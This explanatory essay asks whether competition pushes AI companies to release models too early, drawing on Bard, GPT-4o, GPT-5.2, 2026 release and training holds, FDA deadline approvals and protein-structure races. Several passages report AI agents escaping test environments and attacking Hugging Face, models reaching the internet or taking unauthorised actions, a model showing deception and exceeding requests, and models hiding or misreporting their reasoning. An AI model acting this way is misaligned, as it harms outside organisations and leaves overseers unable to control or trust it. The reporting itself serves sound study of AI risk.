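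In March, members of Gennai's team formally warned in a risk evaluation that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. Gennai overruled the evaluation, according to people familiar with the matter. She replied that the decision wasn't hers alone, and that she had added to the list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business. Those leaders approved a limited experimental launch with stronger safeguards and disclaimers, and Google opened Bard to the public soon afterwards.

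The Bloomberg investigation describes no injury from Bard's advice. That doesn't show that the launch was safe, because a diver who follows bad advice may never mention the chatbot. But people could already ask ChatGPT the same questions, and some Google employees believed that Bard was safer than ChatGPT and that the company had tested it enough. If they were right, delaying Bard another month would have prevented little harm. Other employees thought an early release would help Google improve the technology faster through public feedback.

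### A week of tests before GPT-4o's first launch

The original launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 may have left too little time for safety tests to influence the decision. The Washington Post reported in July 2024, citing three people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI's leaders had set a launch date and that some safety staff felt pressure to rush the tests for catastrophic risks. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. The company had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began.

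Employees complained, but the testers compressed their work into one week. They expected the model to pass. Many employees were bothered that OpenAI treated its new safety procedure as an afterthought in its first major use. Jan Leike, who had co-led a team working on the dangers of far more advanced AI, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

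OpenAI denied cutting corners. A member of the preparedness team, which ran the tests, admitted that the schedule had been "squeezed" but said a week was enough to complete them. The team had rehearsed in advance and had human evaluators ready in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It had also warned the Safety Advisory Group that there would be little time to study the results. The company said it had held back some of the model's audio and visual features for further safety work, and it promised more time in the future.

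The team and company leaders had also agreed on a fallback in April. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This was sensible because OpenAI could have rejected the newest version and still kept its launch date, losing only that version's improvements. But the plan could help only if the tests covered a problem and a week was long enough to find it.

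OpenAI later published the results, which rated the model low risk in three of the four categories and on the border of medium in the fourth, persuasion. No catastrophe followed, so the staff who expected the model to pass were probably right about those risks, and an extra month of the same tests might have changed nothing. But as with Dillon and Tinsley's near-misses, a good outcome is little help in judging whether the process would have caught a dangerous model. A launch party before the results is weak evidence of what OpenAI would have done with a bad result, but it suggests that the leaders expected to release something on that date.

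### GPT-5.2 and the answer to Gemini 3

By late 2025 Google was the one putting pressure on OpenAI. Its new model, Gemini 3, had overtaken OpenAI's on a public leaderboard, and Altman declared a "code red" of his own in a memo. According to Fortune (2025), he postponed other projects, including plans for advertising, to improve ChatGPT. OpenAI was therefore willing to delay other work, including a future source of revenue, but not the product that competed with Google's.

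Briefly's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 'code red' response to Google is coming next week* relays a report by The Verge that OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.2 later in December but moved the date up to about December 9 because of competition. OpenAI launched the model on December 11, so the change was at most about three weeks. According to the Wall Street Journal article that Low reposted, executives overruled some employees who wanted to postpone the release to have more time to improve the model. The article doesn't name the executives. It also doesn't report that the employees were worried about safety, so they may just have wanted a better product.

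According to the same article, OpenAI feared that if rivals kept taking its customers, it might be unable to pay for computing contracts worth up to $1.4 trillion. Three more weeks of work on one model would have added only a little to that risk, but during a code red it would have been easy to blame the delay for more.

*OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025) reports that Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said the code red had helped with the release of GPT-5.2 but wasn't the reason it came out that week. She said the company had worked on the model for many months. Customers had also been testing it for several weeks. This is good evidence that OpenAI didn't build GPT-5.2 in a panic, but executives could still have brought forward the launch of a nearly finished model.

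Simo also said that GPT-5.2 was safer on "pretty much every dimension". The technology newsletter Platformer notes that OpenAI's published test results showed better responses on suicide, self-harm and mental health, although it also thought that people who favoured growth were increasingly winning arguments inside the company. If the new model did answer people in distress better, postponing it would have left them with the worse version for a few more weeks. For that kind of harm, *R*, the reduction in harm from waiting, would have been negative unless the extra work improved the model enough to outweigh the delay. The reports on GPT-5.2 are therefore fair evidence that rivals can affect a launch date, but poor evidence that the public was worse off as a result.

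### When the release date shortened the tests themselves

Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), which carries a New York Times report, describes a more recent case. Two OpenAI employees emailed top executives because they were worried that nobody was properly monitoring the company's newest models during tests. The executives rejected their safety request, replying that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The two employees said OpenAI added no security measures.

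The break-in at Hugging Face followed months later, and OpenAI's models attacked other organisations too. The warning became public only because reporters saw the messages.

Of these cases, this one matches the claim most closely, because the executives weighed a definite date against a danger that had not yet happened. Better monitoring might have caught the models earlier, though the report doesn't establish that it would have stopped them. The damage also happened before any release. Even a gatekeeper with perfect judgement who reviewed the finished models would have been too late, because the launch date had already affected how the company tested them.

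### How much the remembered cases can prove

Journalists investigate launches that go wrong and then look for people who objected. In a large company they will often find some, which can be misleading. Suppose a company launches 200 updates, including 30 that testers are uneasy about. Three of those 30 go badly wrong, and so do three of the other 170.

News readers would hear about the three cases in which the company ignored a warning and people got hurt, but not about the 27 false alarms. The testers' unease is still useful evidence, because it raises the estimated chance of a bad launch from about 2% to 10%. But delaying all 30 updates would mean 27 unnecessary delays. Even if the extra time always revealed the flaw, delaying them all would be worthwhile only if one bad launch did more harm than ten delays.

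A bad launch like the April 2025 update could easily do more than ten times the damage of a delay, since waiting a week or two would have cost so little. If each delay cost $400 million, as in the earlier invented case, a bad launch would have to do more than $4 billion in damage to exceed that ratio. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o by May 2025. It hasn't said whether testers felt that the others were slightly off too, so outsiders can't tell how reliable that feeling was as a warning.

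A second difficulty is that outsiders almost never see what the person deciding on a release read. Nobody has published the risk evaluation of Bard or the messages in which employees asked for more time on GPT-5.2. Those documents could help show whether a company went ahead because others would bear the harm or because it weighed the costs badly. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update is the closest thing to such a document, but the company wrote it after the failure, when the testers' hints may have seemed more important than they did before the launch.

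Employees' accounts have a similar weakness. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, draws on more than two dozen sources and reports that staff who know what releasing the newest models could do fear that executives will choose profits over safety. When she wrote, both companies had much more powerful models they had not released. The employees may be right about what will happen, but their fears don't document a decision to release a model.

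Google's history is the best evidence that AI companies are not always pushed toward release. For years it had technology that it could have offered to the public but mostly held back, at least partly out of caution. An embarrassing answer from a chatbot would have been easy to see and to blame on Google, while few people outside the company could have said what they were missing. Harm was therefore more visible than the drawbacks of delay until ChatGPT appeared and reversed this. If Google's caution kept a useful product from people for a year or two, that was a real loss, though reporters did not look into it.

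## Releases and training runs that were held back

Like Google, Anthropic had an unreleased chatbot in 2022. It had built the first version of Claude before ChatGPT appeared, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says it delayed the release by about six months because it was unsure how safe the technology was and whether it wanted to be the one to start a race. He said this in a Council on Foreign Relations interview, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, after the host asked how he would answer a cynic who thought the company's mission was marketing. He thinks the delay had "real commercial consequences", since Anthropic might otherwise have had some of ChatGPT's success.

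This case counts against the claim that visible losses push companies toward releasing, because Anthropic held Claude back even though Claude had hurt nobody and the company had measured no danger. But no chatbot had become popular when Anthropic decided to wait, so it couldn't yet see what it would lose by waiting. Google held back under the same conditions. Anthropic opened Claude to customers in March 2023, so some of the delay probably came after ChatGPT had shown what Anthropic was missing, and that part of the delay is better evidence against the claim. All of this evidence rests on Amodei's recollection, which he offered in the company's defence.

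By 2026 the leading companies knew much more about how much a late model could hurt them, but they still held several back. In some cases a company kept a model from the public (a *release hold*), and in others it stopped or postponed building one (a *training hold*). A training hold may also delay a later release, but outsiders can't tell by how much.

| Kind | Model or company | What set off the hold | Length | What customers had meanwhile |
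|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | First Claude, 2022 | Doubts about its safety and about starting a race | About six months | ChatGPT, from November 2022 |
| Release | Claude Mythos, April 2026 | Skill at finding and exploiting software flaws | About two months | Older Claude models |
| Release | Astra, August 2026 | OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities | 27 days from announcement to release | GPT-5.6 |
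| Release | GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Deception and exceeding instructions | Open-ended when announced | Astra |
| Release | New Claude models, autumn 2026 | Weak safeguards against misuse | Until the safeguards improve | Existing Claude models |
| Training | OpenAI, July 2026 | The attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks; until August 28 for the largest run | GPT-5.6 |
| Training | Anthropic, summer 2026 | Unauthorised actions by its models | Several weeks | Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5 |
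| Training | OpenAI, September 2026 | A model reached the internet without permission | 11 days | Astra |
| Training | Anthropic, November 2026 | A decision to raise its standards | At least six weeks | Existing Claude models |

### Models kept from the public

Anthropic withheld Mythos, its most capable model for cyberattack and defence, from general release in April 2026. It released a safer version in June, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, and Dianne Penn, a head of product management, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that launch. A hold like this sets a company back less than it seems to, because staff can keep using the model and selected partners can get early access. The wait was about a third as long as the 24-week head start that performed best in Landolt and colleagues' model, although the comparison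 is loose because the June version was also safer.

OpenAI delayed Astra under a framework it first published in December 2023, well before any model had the capabilities that the framework calls Critical. A model counts as Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. It stopped all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

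A threshold like this increases the personal risk of approving a release. Once staff have concluded that a model may be Critical, anyone who releases it without the required safeguards breaks a published rule on a known date. The harm is still uncertain, but the decision to ignore it can be traced to the people who made it. OpenAI's framework therefore created some of the accountability that would have followed an accident, before any accident had happened.

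Customers waited 27 days from that announcement to the release, though some of those days may not have been a delay, because OpenAI had not published a launch date. The released model, Astra, behaved better than its predecessor in at least one respect. OpenAI tested whether models would try to break into surrounding systems when given a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards on OpenAI's public products, tried in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. However, OpenAI attributes Astra's better behaviour to several long-running projects, so the extra weeks may have contributed little.

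OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of how it behaved. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company had planned to release it in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond a request without checking back.

According to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), GPT-6.1 Astra had become more persistent at finishing tasks. The flaw was closely related to that persistence, which customers want in a model that works unsupervised. After the GPT-4o update of April 2025, OpenAI had promised to treat deception, among other problems, as a possible reason to stop a launch. The GPT-6.1 Astra case is public evidence that it has done so at least once.

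Customers still had the first Astra, which was less than four weeks old. Ray writes that OpenAI would not release the new version, while Beaumont calls the decision a delay. The difference matters little to customers if a later version soon replaces the withheld one, because they go without the improvement only until then.

In the autumn, Anthropic paused general release of new frontier models. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company did so because its misuse classifiers, which detect people using a model for harm, were not good enough for more capable models. This pause has no fixed end, and the six weeks in the headline refer to a separate pause in training.

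AI Futures Notes argued that holding a model back from the public does little about dangers inside the company. Anthropic has partly addressed this objection by limiting its employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes a further experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. The wait is short, but it delays the research that AI Futures Notes raised concerns about.

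### Training that stopped

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment, and hundreds of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI immediately stopped some of its research and then decided case by case what could resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error, on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until August 28.

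OpenAI's executives spoke openly about the disruption. According to Forkast, Sam Altman told TIME that "getting AI safety right is more important than any company's momentum". Mia Glaese, who leads the company's safety and alignment research, said in August that it was "very far from everything running back to normal". Outsiders can't tell from either statement how much later the next model will be.

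Anthropic stopped less of its work. Its own models had taken unauthorised actions in incidents that became public in July, including one during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks, along with outside tests of those models' cyber skills. Most of the training had resumed by September 1.

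Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, and product teams stopped developing new features. Engineers could return only after their team had met certain security criteria. These changes had a commercial cost, since customers notice missing features. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) dates the first transfers to April, so the July incidents can't explain all of that cost.

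Anthropic's written policy gave it less reason to stop than OpenAI's did. In February, Anthropic had withdrawn a commitment to pause training if its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. It still paused some training within six months, which suggests that the written policy was not the main influence on its decision.

On September 20, an OpenAI model in training reached the internet without permission, despite the company's improved controls. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company stopped training its most advanced models until it had confirmed a fix and attacked its own system to look for other weaknesses. The pause lasted 11 days. The incident shows that the summer's holds had left a gap that OpenAI didn't find until a model got through it.

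The damage OpenAI described was slight. (Transluce, an independent research firm, found signs that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange the same weekend.) In Dillon and Tinsley's experiments, people who learned of near-misses tended to take more risk. OpenAI took less, so this pause is stronger counter-evidence than the one in July. But the company had good reason to see the escape as a near-disaster, because an actual disaster had happened two months earlier.

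In its latest training hold, Anthropic moved the start of *pretraining*, the first and longest stage of building a model, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces the announcement in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. No incident prompted the delay. Anthropic decided that its next generation of models needed better security and alignment than it had. It mainly wants to protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it, and to make the model behave as intended more reliably. Amodei says the company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January.

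He calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap is three months, a six-week delay uses up half of it. Six weeks may also bring as much progress now as twelve did a year earlier. Ortutay reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had been then.

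The figures used earlier for Anthropic's sales allow a rough estimate of the cost of a hold. If the new model would bring in 13% of revenue and customers would spend half of that elsewhere, six weeks without it would cost about $500 million at the third quarter's rate of sales. The loss could be smaller, because Anthropic may make up some of the time in later stages of training. Neither company put a dollar figure on a hold in the statements quoted here.

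### Incidents, thresholds and unmeasured harm

Months before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's executives had turned down the two employees who were worried about poor monitoring during tests. After the attack, OpenAI stopped training for two weeks and expanded its monitoring. The danger the employees had described was much the same before and after, but now it had caused harm that could be attributed to OpenAI, with a known date and victim.

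Kahn reports that OpenAI has since acknowledged dozens more incidents in which its agents took unauthorised actions, some of them affecting government websites in the United States and Australia. As of September 25, the September escape was the only one OpenAI had reported from after July 20, so the earlier ones happened while training continued as normal. OpenAI may not have known about them at the time, since a gatekeeper would be expected to miss harm that leaves no clear trail.

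This sequence fits the claim, but it also fits sound judgement, because an attack is evidence about how likely attacks are. Suppose executives had thought there was a 90% chance that such attacks happened in 1% of months, and a 10% chance that they happened in 20% of months. They would have put the overall risk at 2.9% a month. After an attack in the next month, they should have raised that estimate to about 14%. One incident can therefore raise the estimated risk from too low to justify a pause to high enough, without any bias.

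The attack probably also raised *s*, the share of harm that a company expects to bear. A company can blame the customer who misuses a released model, but it has nobody else to blame when its own agents attack someone during its tests. Even a selfish company therefore has a reason to be more careful in training than at release. This means the externality explanation fits the training holds better than misweighing does, although both could have contributed to the executives' earlier refusal.

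The hold on GPT-6.1 Astra's release was based on a measured capability, supported by experts' assessments. OpenAI had observed how the model behaved but could not point to anyone it had harmed, and outsiders can't tell from Jain's phrase about a bar where that bar was. Mythos and the other unreleased Claude models also raised fears that an attacker could use a capable model to cause a disaster. The victims of such an attack would know about it, even if they could not say which model the attacker had used.

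Only two of the nine holds, the first Claude in 2022 and Anthropic's pretraining delay in November 2026, seem to have been based on unmeasured harm alone. Anthropic made the first decision before ChatGPT showed what a company could lose by waiting. It made the second after five months of incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic that kept attention on the danger. Even so, the November delay is probably the best evidence against the claim. Anthropic knew that rivals were close, its own development was speeding up, and no particular event forced it to act.

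None of these holds was made to prevent spread-out harm, such as slightly worse answers to many users in distress. OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update in 2025 only after users had complained in public. Companies publicise holds that reflect well on them, so short delays over undramatic harms could easily go uncounted. For example, if OpenAI quietly held back a chatbot update for two more weeks because testers thought it too eager to please, nobody outside the company would hear of it.

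### Other reasons to wait

A company can benefit from telling people that it held back a release or training run. Amodei writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the same practice. If he is right, caution brings benefits that an executive can see, such as new staff.

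Nolan writes that OpenAI and Anthropic appeared to be competing to look more attentive to safety, without slowing down so much that customers left. OpenAI also risked losing sales of AI for defence against cyberattacks, which it regards as a critical source of revenue (Fortune, 2026), because security would be hard to sell while its own agents were breaking into other people's systems. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, argues that spending billions on a race for the most capable model may be a poor sales pitch anyway.

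The timing of the announcements only partly supports the explanation that the companies were seeking publicity. Amodei revealed the pretraining delay in an essay promoting new legislation, 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading. But Anthropic disclosed its summer pauses only when most of the training had resumed, and OpenAI confirmed the hold on GPT-6.1 Astra after the Wall Street Journal had reported it. A company that wanted praise for stopping would have had reason to announce it sooner.

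A training hold is also hard to verify. In the comments on StanislavKrym's post, one reader asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have moved its computing power to the later stages anyway. Another replied that an insider would probably expose a sham. The first reader's suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic has been short of computing power, and chips that don't pretrain a model in December can serve customers instead. Anthropic would then lose less by the delay, though the delay could still be real. Records of what the chips did during the six weeks would show how much Anthropic gave up.

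A shortage of computing power is a weaker explanation for OpenAI's holds, because the new monitoring uses more of it and the stated fault in GPT-6.1 Astra was its behaviour. Some holds may still have done little commercial harm because they came close to product launches, and a company with a new product on sale can stop training for a fortnight without customers noticing. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July, shortly before its first pause, and Astra 17 days before the second. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5 on July 24, close to the start of its pauses.

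AI companies faced government pressure throughout. In June the US government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. By August it was working on a process for evaluating models before release, and a White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plan to delay GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI confirmed the hold the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. Amodei's essay appeared less than a month after a midterm election in which, as CyberScoop notes, many voters had turned against AI. An executive who released a troublesome model in those months risked being ordered by the government to withdraw it, though none of this shows that officials ordered a hold.

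Rivals were also slowing down, and as in the invented case earlier, a company loses less by delaying if its rivals wait too. OpenAI and Anthropic both cut back training in the summer, but Anthropic didn't say so until September 1, so OpenAI could hardly have relied on it in August. By November, Anthropic knew about OpenAI's September pause and the hold on GPT-6.1 Astra. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post estimated that safety problems had delayed OpenAI in the autumn by about as much time as Anthropic was giving up. If so, Anthropic could wait six weeks and lose little ground to OpenAI, though it might still lose ground to Google and the Chinese companies.

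Amodei says Anthropic has "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" at many points to serve its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, partly agrees, saying that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced to act by circumstances in ways that aren't obvious. The November delay could be an example of Anthropic doing the right thing, or circumstances could have forced it. The $500 million cost would be worth it to the owners if the six weeks made a disaster that destroys a tenth of the company's value about a third of a percentage point less likely. A purely self-interested company might therefore have made the same choice.

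### What staff ask for and what they fear

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan reports that it asked the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow the development of the most advanced AI if necessary. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed it. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it within hours.

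Amodei's signature is the most relevant to the claim because he helps decide Anthropic's releases. Someone who understood the danger but expected rivals to take the customers would have a very good reason to ask for outside help in slowing down, while someone who gave too little weight to the harm would have none. The letter therefore supports competition as an explanation, much as in the models of racing companies. The support is only moderate, because Amodei gave up little by signing and a rule that binds every company could suit one that is already ahead.

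Some people in the industry saw the summer's training pauses as a direct result of the letter. Roon, a popular AI commentator, wrote that next time the companies should pause "proactively before there's any absurd loss of control events". OpenAI attributed its pause to the attack and to Astra's test results, so the letter was probably at most an additional influence. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, called the pauses a good first step. He said that companies needed to slow down in ways others could predict and verify, and that serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing.

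Four months later, employees were less confident that their companies would wait. More than two dozen people interviewed by Mills for Axios said that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the newest internal models could be released safely. In internal tests the models had become difficult or impossible to control, and the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a false account of it. Some insiders thought researchers could solve these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

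Several employees also told Mills that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. They were accusing executives of giving the risks too little weight, whereas the letter describes leaders who see the danger and want help slowing down. Both could be true of different executives. The employees may also be inferring what executives believe from their decisions, and a chief executive who fears losing to a rival can make the same decisions as one who doesn't take the danger seriously.

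An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us" and had already delayed pretraining to allow more time for security. Anthropic's statement came six days before Amodei's essay, so the delay was already partly known when the shares rose on November 30.

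The spokesperson also said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. Staff at both companies were debating whether to keep the most advanced models for internal use instead of releasing them. Under that plan, a company could still use the models for its own research or sell products built on them. It would give up some sales, but the risk of losing control of a model during training or research would remain.

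## Evidence from drug review, laboratory science, aircraft and oil drilling

AI companies have made too few release decisions in public for anyone to measure how often time pressure leads to a bad one. By contrast, drug regulators have approved thousands of medicines, and their records include what later happened to patients. Biologists have put tens of thousands of protein structures into a public database that scores the quality of each. With this many cases, researchers can compare hurried decisions with unhurried ones, instead of starting from a disaster and looking back for a warning.

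### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Until 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no time limit for reviewing a new drug. Congress then let it charge drug companies fees in return for faster decisions. The FDA had to decide 90% of applications within six months for priority drugs, which offer a significant improvement on existing treatment, and within twelve months for the rest. Congress cut the twelve-month limit to ten months in 1997. If the FDA missed these targets, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars that paid for its staff.

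In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn, reported that 14% of drugs approved shortly before these deadlines later had a severe safety problem, compared with 3% of other drugs. They counted a drug if it left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box", the most serious warning on a US drug label. The FDA economist Clark Nardinelli and two colleagues challenged the result, and the agency pointed out mistakes in the data. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five black-box warnings, but said the FDA's own records had missed many too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives his corrected figures as 15% of 88 near-deadline drugs and 5% of 226 others.

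Those percentages amount to about 13 problem drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. At the second group's rate, the first would have had four or five, so the finding depends on about nine extra problem drugs. With numbers this small, a dispute over a few warnings matters, although a gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, first checked whether deadlines had changed the timing of FDA drug approvals. Under the six-month limit, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in month six as in month four. By month eight, the chance had fallen to about a twelfth of its peak. Before the limit, month six had been a slow month for approvals. Approvals of other drugs clustered in month twelve at first, and in month ten after Congress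 shortened their limit.

They then compared the later safety records of 337 drugs. Those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. They adjusted for the disease, the drug's priority status, the company's experience and the number of drugs already available for the same disease. Safety withdrawals are rare, so the second figure is based on few cases.

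Difficult drugs may take longer to review and also cause more problems later, which could produce this pattern even if reviewers didn't rush. But Carpenter and colleagues' comparison group includes drugs approved after the deadline, which took even longer to review. This weakens the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the group also includes quick, easy approvals.

Their explanation of why an agency would rush closely resembles the claim about AI companies. A missed deadline is easy to see and quickly punished, while the costs of poor decisions, they write, "are uncertain, are poorly measured, and develop only over the long run". The FDA sells no drugs, so this kind of pressure can arise without a profit motive. It can also arise without the agency weighing the costs wrongly, since the FDA did stand to lose money by being late.

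A review can be rushed even when the drug deserves approval. Data on the FDA's advisory committees suggest that the deadlines cut short the last stage of review, when staff settle the warnings on the label and plan how to manage known risks. A fixed launch date could likewise cut short an AI company's work on safeguards if staff leave it until last. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that the deadlines may have done more good than harm, because patients got useful drugs sooner.

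### The December surge

Approvals also bunch before dates that carry no penalty. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, collected approvals since 1980 from the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. December accounted for 18.6% of them, more than double the average for other months. Approvals also rose at the end of each month. They rose before Thanksgiving only in the United States, and before Lunar New Year only in the Asian countries.

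Cohen and colleagues know of no regulator that had a formal target for the calendar year, and the FDA reports its output for a year that ends in September. They think reviewers were trying to finish pending reviews before the calendar year ended.

Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports of adverse effects than other drugs for the same disease approved in the same year. The European estimate is statistically strong, while the American one is significant only at the loosest of the usual thresholds. The excess was larger in years when regulators left more of their approvals until December.

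Cohen and colleagues checked for innocent explanations. Drugs approved in December were no more novel than others, so regulators didn't seem to be saving their hardest cases for the end of the year. Drugs whose official deadline fell in December didn't have more adverse effects than others. They should have had more if companies were timing weak applications to arrive when reviewers were busy.

The extra adverse effects of drugs approved in December include an estimated 1,400 or more deaths a year in the United States and the European Union. Regulators there approve about 77 drugs each December, and a typical drug approved in another month has about 1,200 reports of adverse effects. If the December drugs have a fifth more, that is about 18,500 extra reports, and 7.6% of American reports involve a death. The estimate is rough because a report doesn't establish that the drug caused the death.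 Cohen and colleagues also couldn't count the patients whom the drugs helped. If regulators are usually too strict, a laxer review in December might do some good, but there would be little reason to relax the standard only in that month.

Misweighing is more plausible here than with the fee deadlines, because if a decision moved from December 30 to January 6, patients would wait only a week longer and the agency would lose no fees. Reviewers may want to finish before a holiday, but that would explain only why they decide quickly, not why they approve. Cohen and colleagues suggest that approvals count as visible output, whereas nobody observes the injuries that a rejection prevented. A gatekeeper at an AI company likewise has difficulty getting credit for the harm that a delay prevented.

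### Races to solve a protein

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and the first team to publish gets the most credit. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied how this competition affects the quality of the work. They used the Protein Data Bank, a public collection that includes objective measures of each structure's quality. One of these is resolution, the fineness of detail in the experimental data, which doesn't depend on how well the paper is written.

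Hill and Stein used facts available before a project began, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it, to predict how often other scientists would cite the result. They then compared projects near the top and bottom of those predictions. The most promising projects were about 60% more likely to involve a race between teams. Scientists finished them more than two months faster, but their protein models were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

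Hill and Stein tested whether structures of promising proteins might be lower in quality because those proteins are harder to solve. They looked at structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose job is to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups have less reason to race, because they publish papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other labs. If difficulty were the whole explanation, quality should have dropped as steeply on promising proteins at these groups as at other labs. It dropped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the genomics groups and about 0.65 at the other labs. Hill and Stein attribute the difference of about 0.4 to competition. The genomics groups also took slightly longer over promising proteins, while the other labs took less time.

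This comparison assumes promising proteins are harder by the same amount for both kinds of team. That may be wrong, because the genomics groups tend to work on smaller and less studied proteins. Controlling for size, however, hardly changed the result.

Hill and Stein avoided the problem with a survey experiment. They asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project, and randomly told some that a rival team was very likely and others that one was very unlikely. Those told to expect a rival thought they would take 11 months, compared with 17 for the others. They also planned fewer quality checks, but only by 3.4% on the survey's index. Most of the six months saved would therefore have to come from something else, such as working longer hours or stopping at a less ambitious result. Researchers in other sciences also said they would hurry if they expected a rival.

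Later teams often redo poor structures, which eventually recovers most of the lost quality. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeat work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. Companies can correct some AI harms in a similar way, for example by replacing a chatbot that flatters people, but they can't undo an attack that someone has already carried out with their model.

Scientists who publish second face a real but moderate penalty. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023), the losing teams were only 2.6% less likely to publish at all. Their projects were nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top journal, and their papers received 21% fewer citations, according to Kellogg Insight (2025). iSchools, an association of university departments, describes a survey of 877 structural biologists in which respondents put the chance that a rival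 would beat them at 27%. They substantially overestimated both that chance and the penalty for losing.

Overestimating the cost of delay pushes a company toward early release, just as giving too little weight to harm does. An AI executive who thinks half the customers will leave during a four-week delay, when only a tenth would, may release too early despite judging the danger correctly. Making the company liable for harm wouldn't correct that mistake, but better data on customer behavior might.

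### When the regulator has reason to wait

Regulators can also be too slow. If a drug injures people, doctors and lawyers can identify the drug and the agency that approved it. A patient who dies while a good drug is under review dies of the disease, and the family may never learn that the drug existed. An official who wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to delay approval. Omission bias, as in the vaccination experiments, would also favor delay.

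In the early 1960s, FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey held up the approval of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in other countries. Her refusal became one of the agency's most celebrated decisions, and President Kennedy gave her a medal. Americans could see what the delay had prevented because other governments had let the drug be sold. An AI company could get the same kind of credit for delaying a model, but only if a rival released a similar one and it did visible damage.

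People who suffer from delay can also make themselves visible by organising. From the 1970s to the 1990s, critics complained that the FDA was too slow. According to Carpenter and colleagues, Congress meant the 1992 deadlines to help organised patients and drug companies. The deadlines gave the FDA a reason to hurry that it had lacked.

Judging whether an agency is too cautious requires estimating the harm from both approving drugs that don't work and rejecting drugs that do. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) offers a method for this, and an earlier version (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015) gives the details. A useless drug sometimes looks effective in a clinical trial by chance, and the usual standard allows this 2.5% of the time, whatever the disease. A stricter standard lets fewer useless drugs through, but in a trial of the same size it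 also rejects more useful ones.

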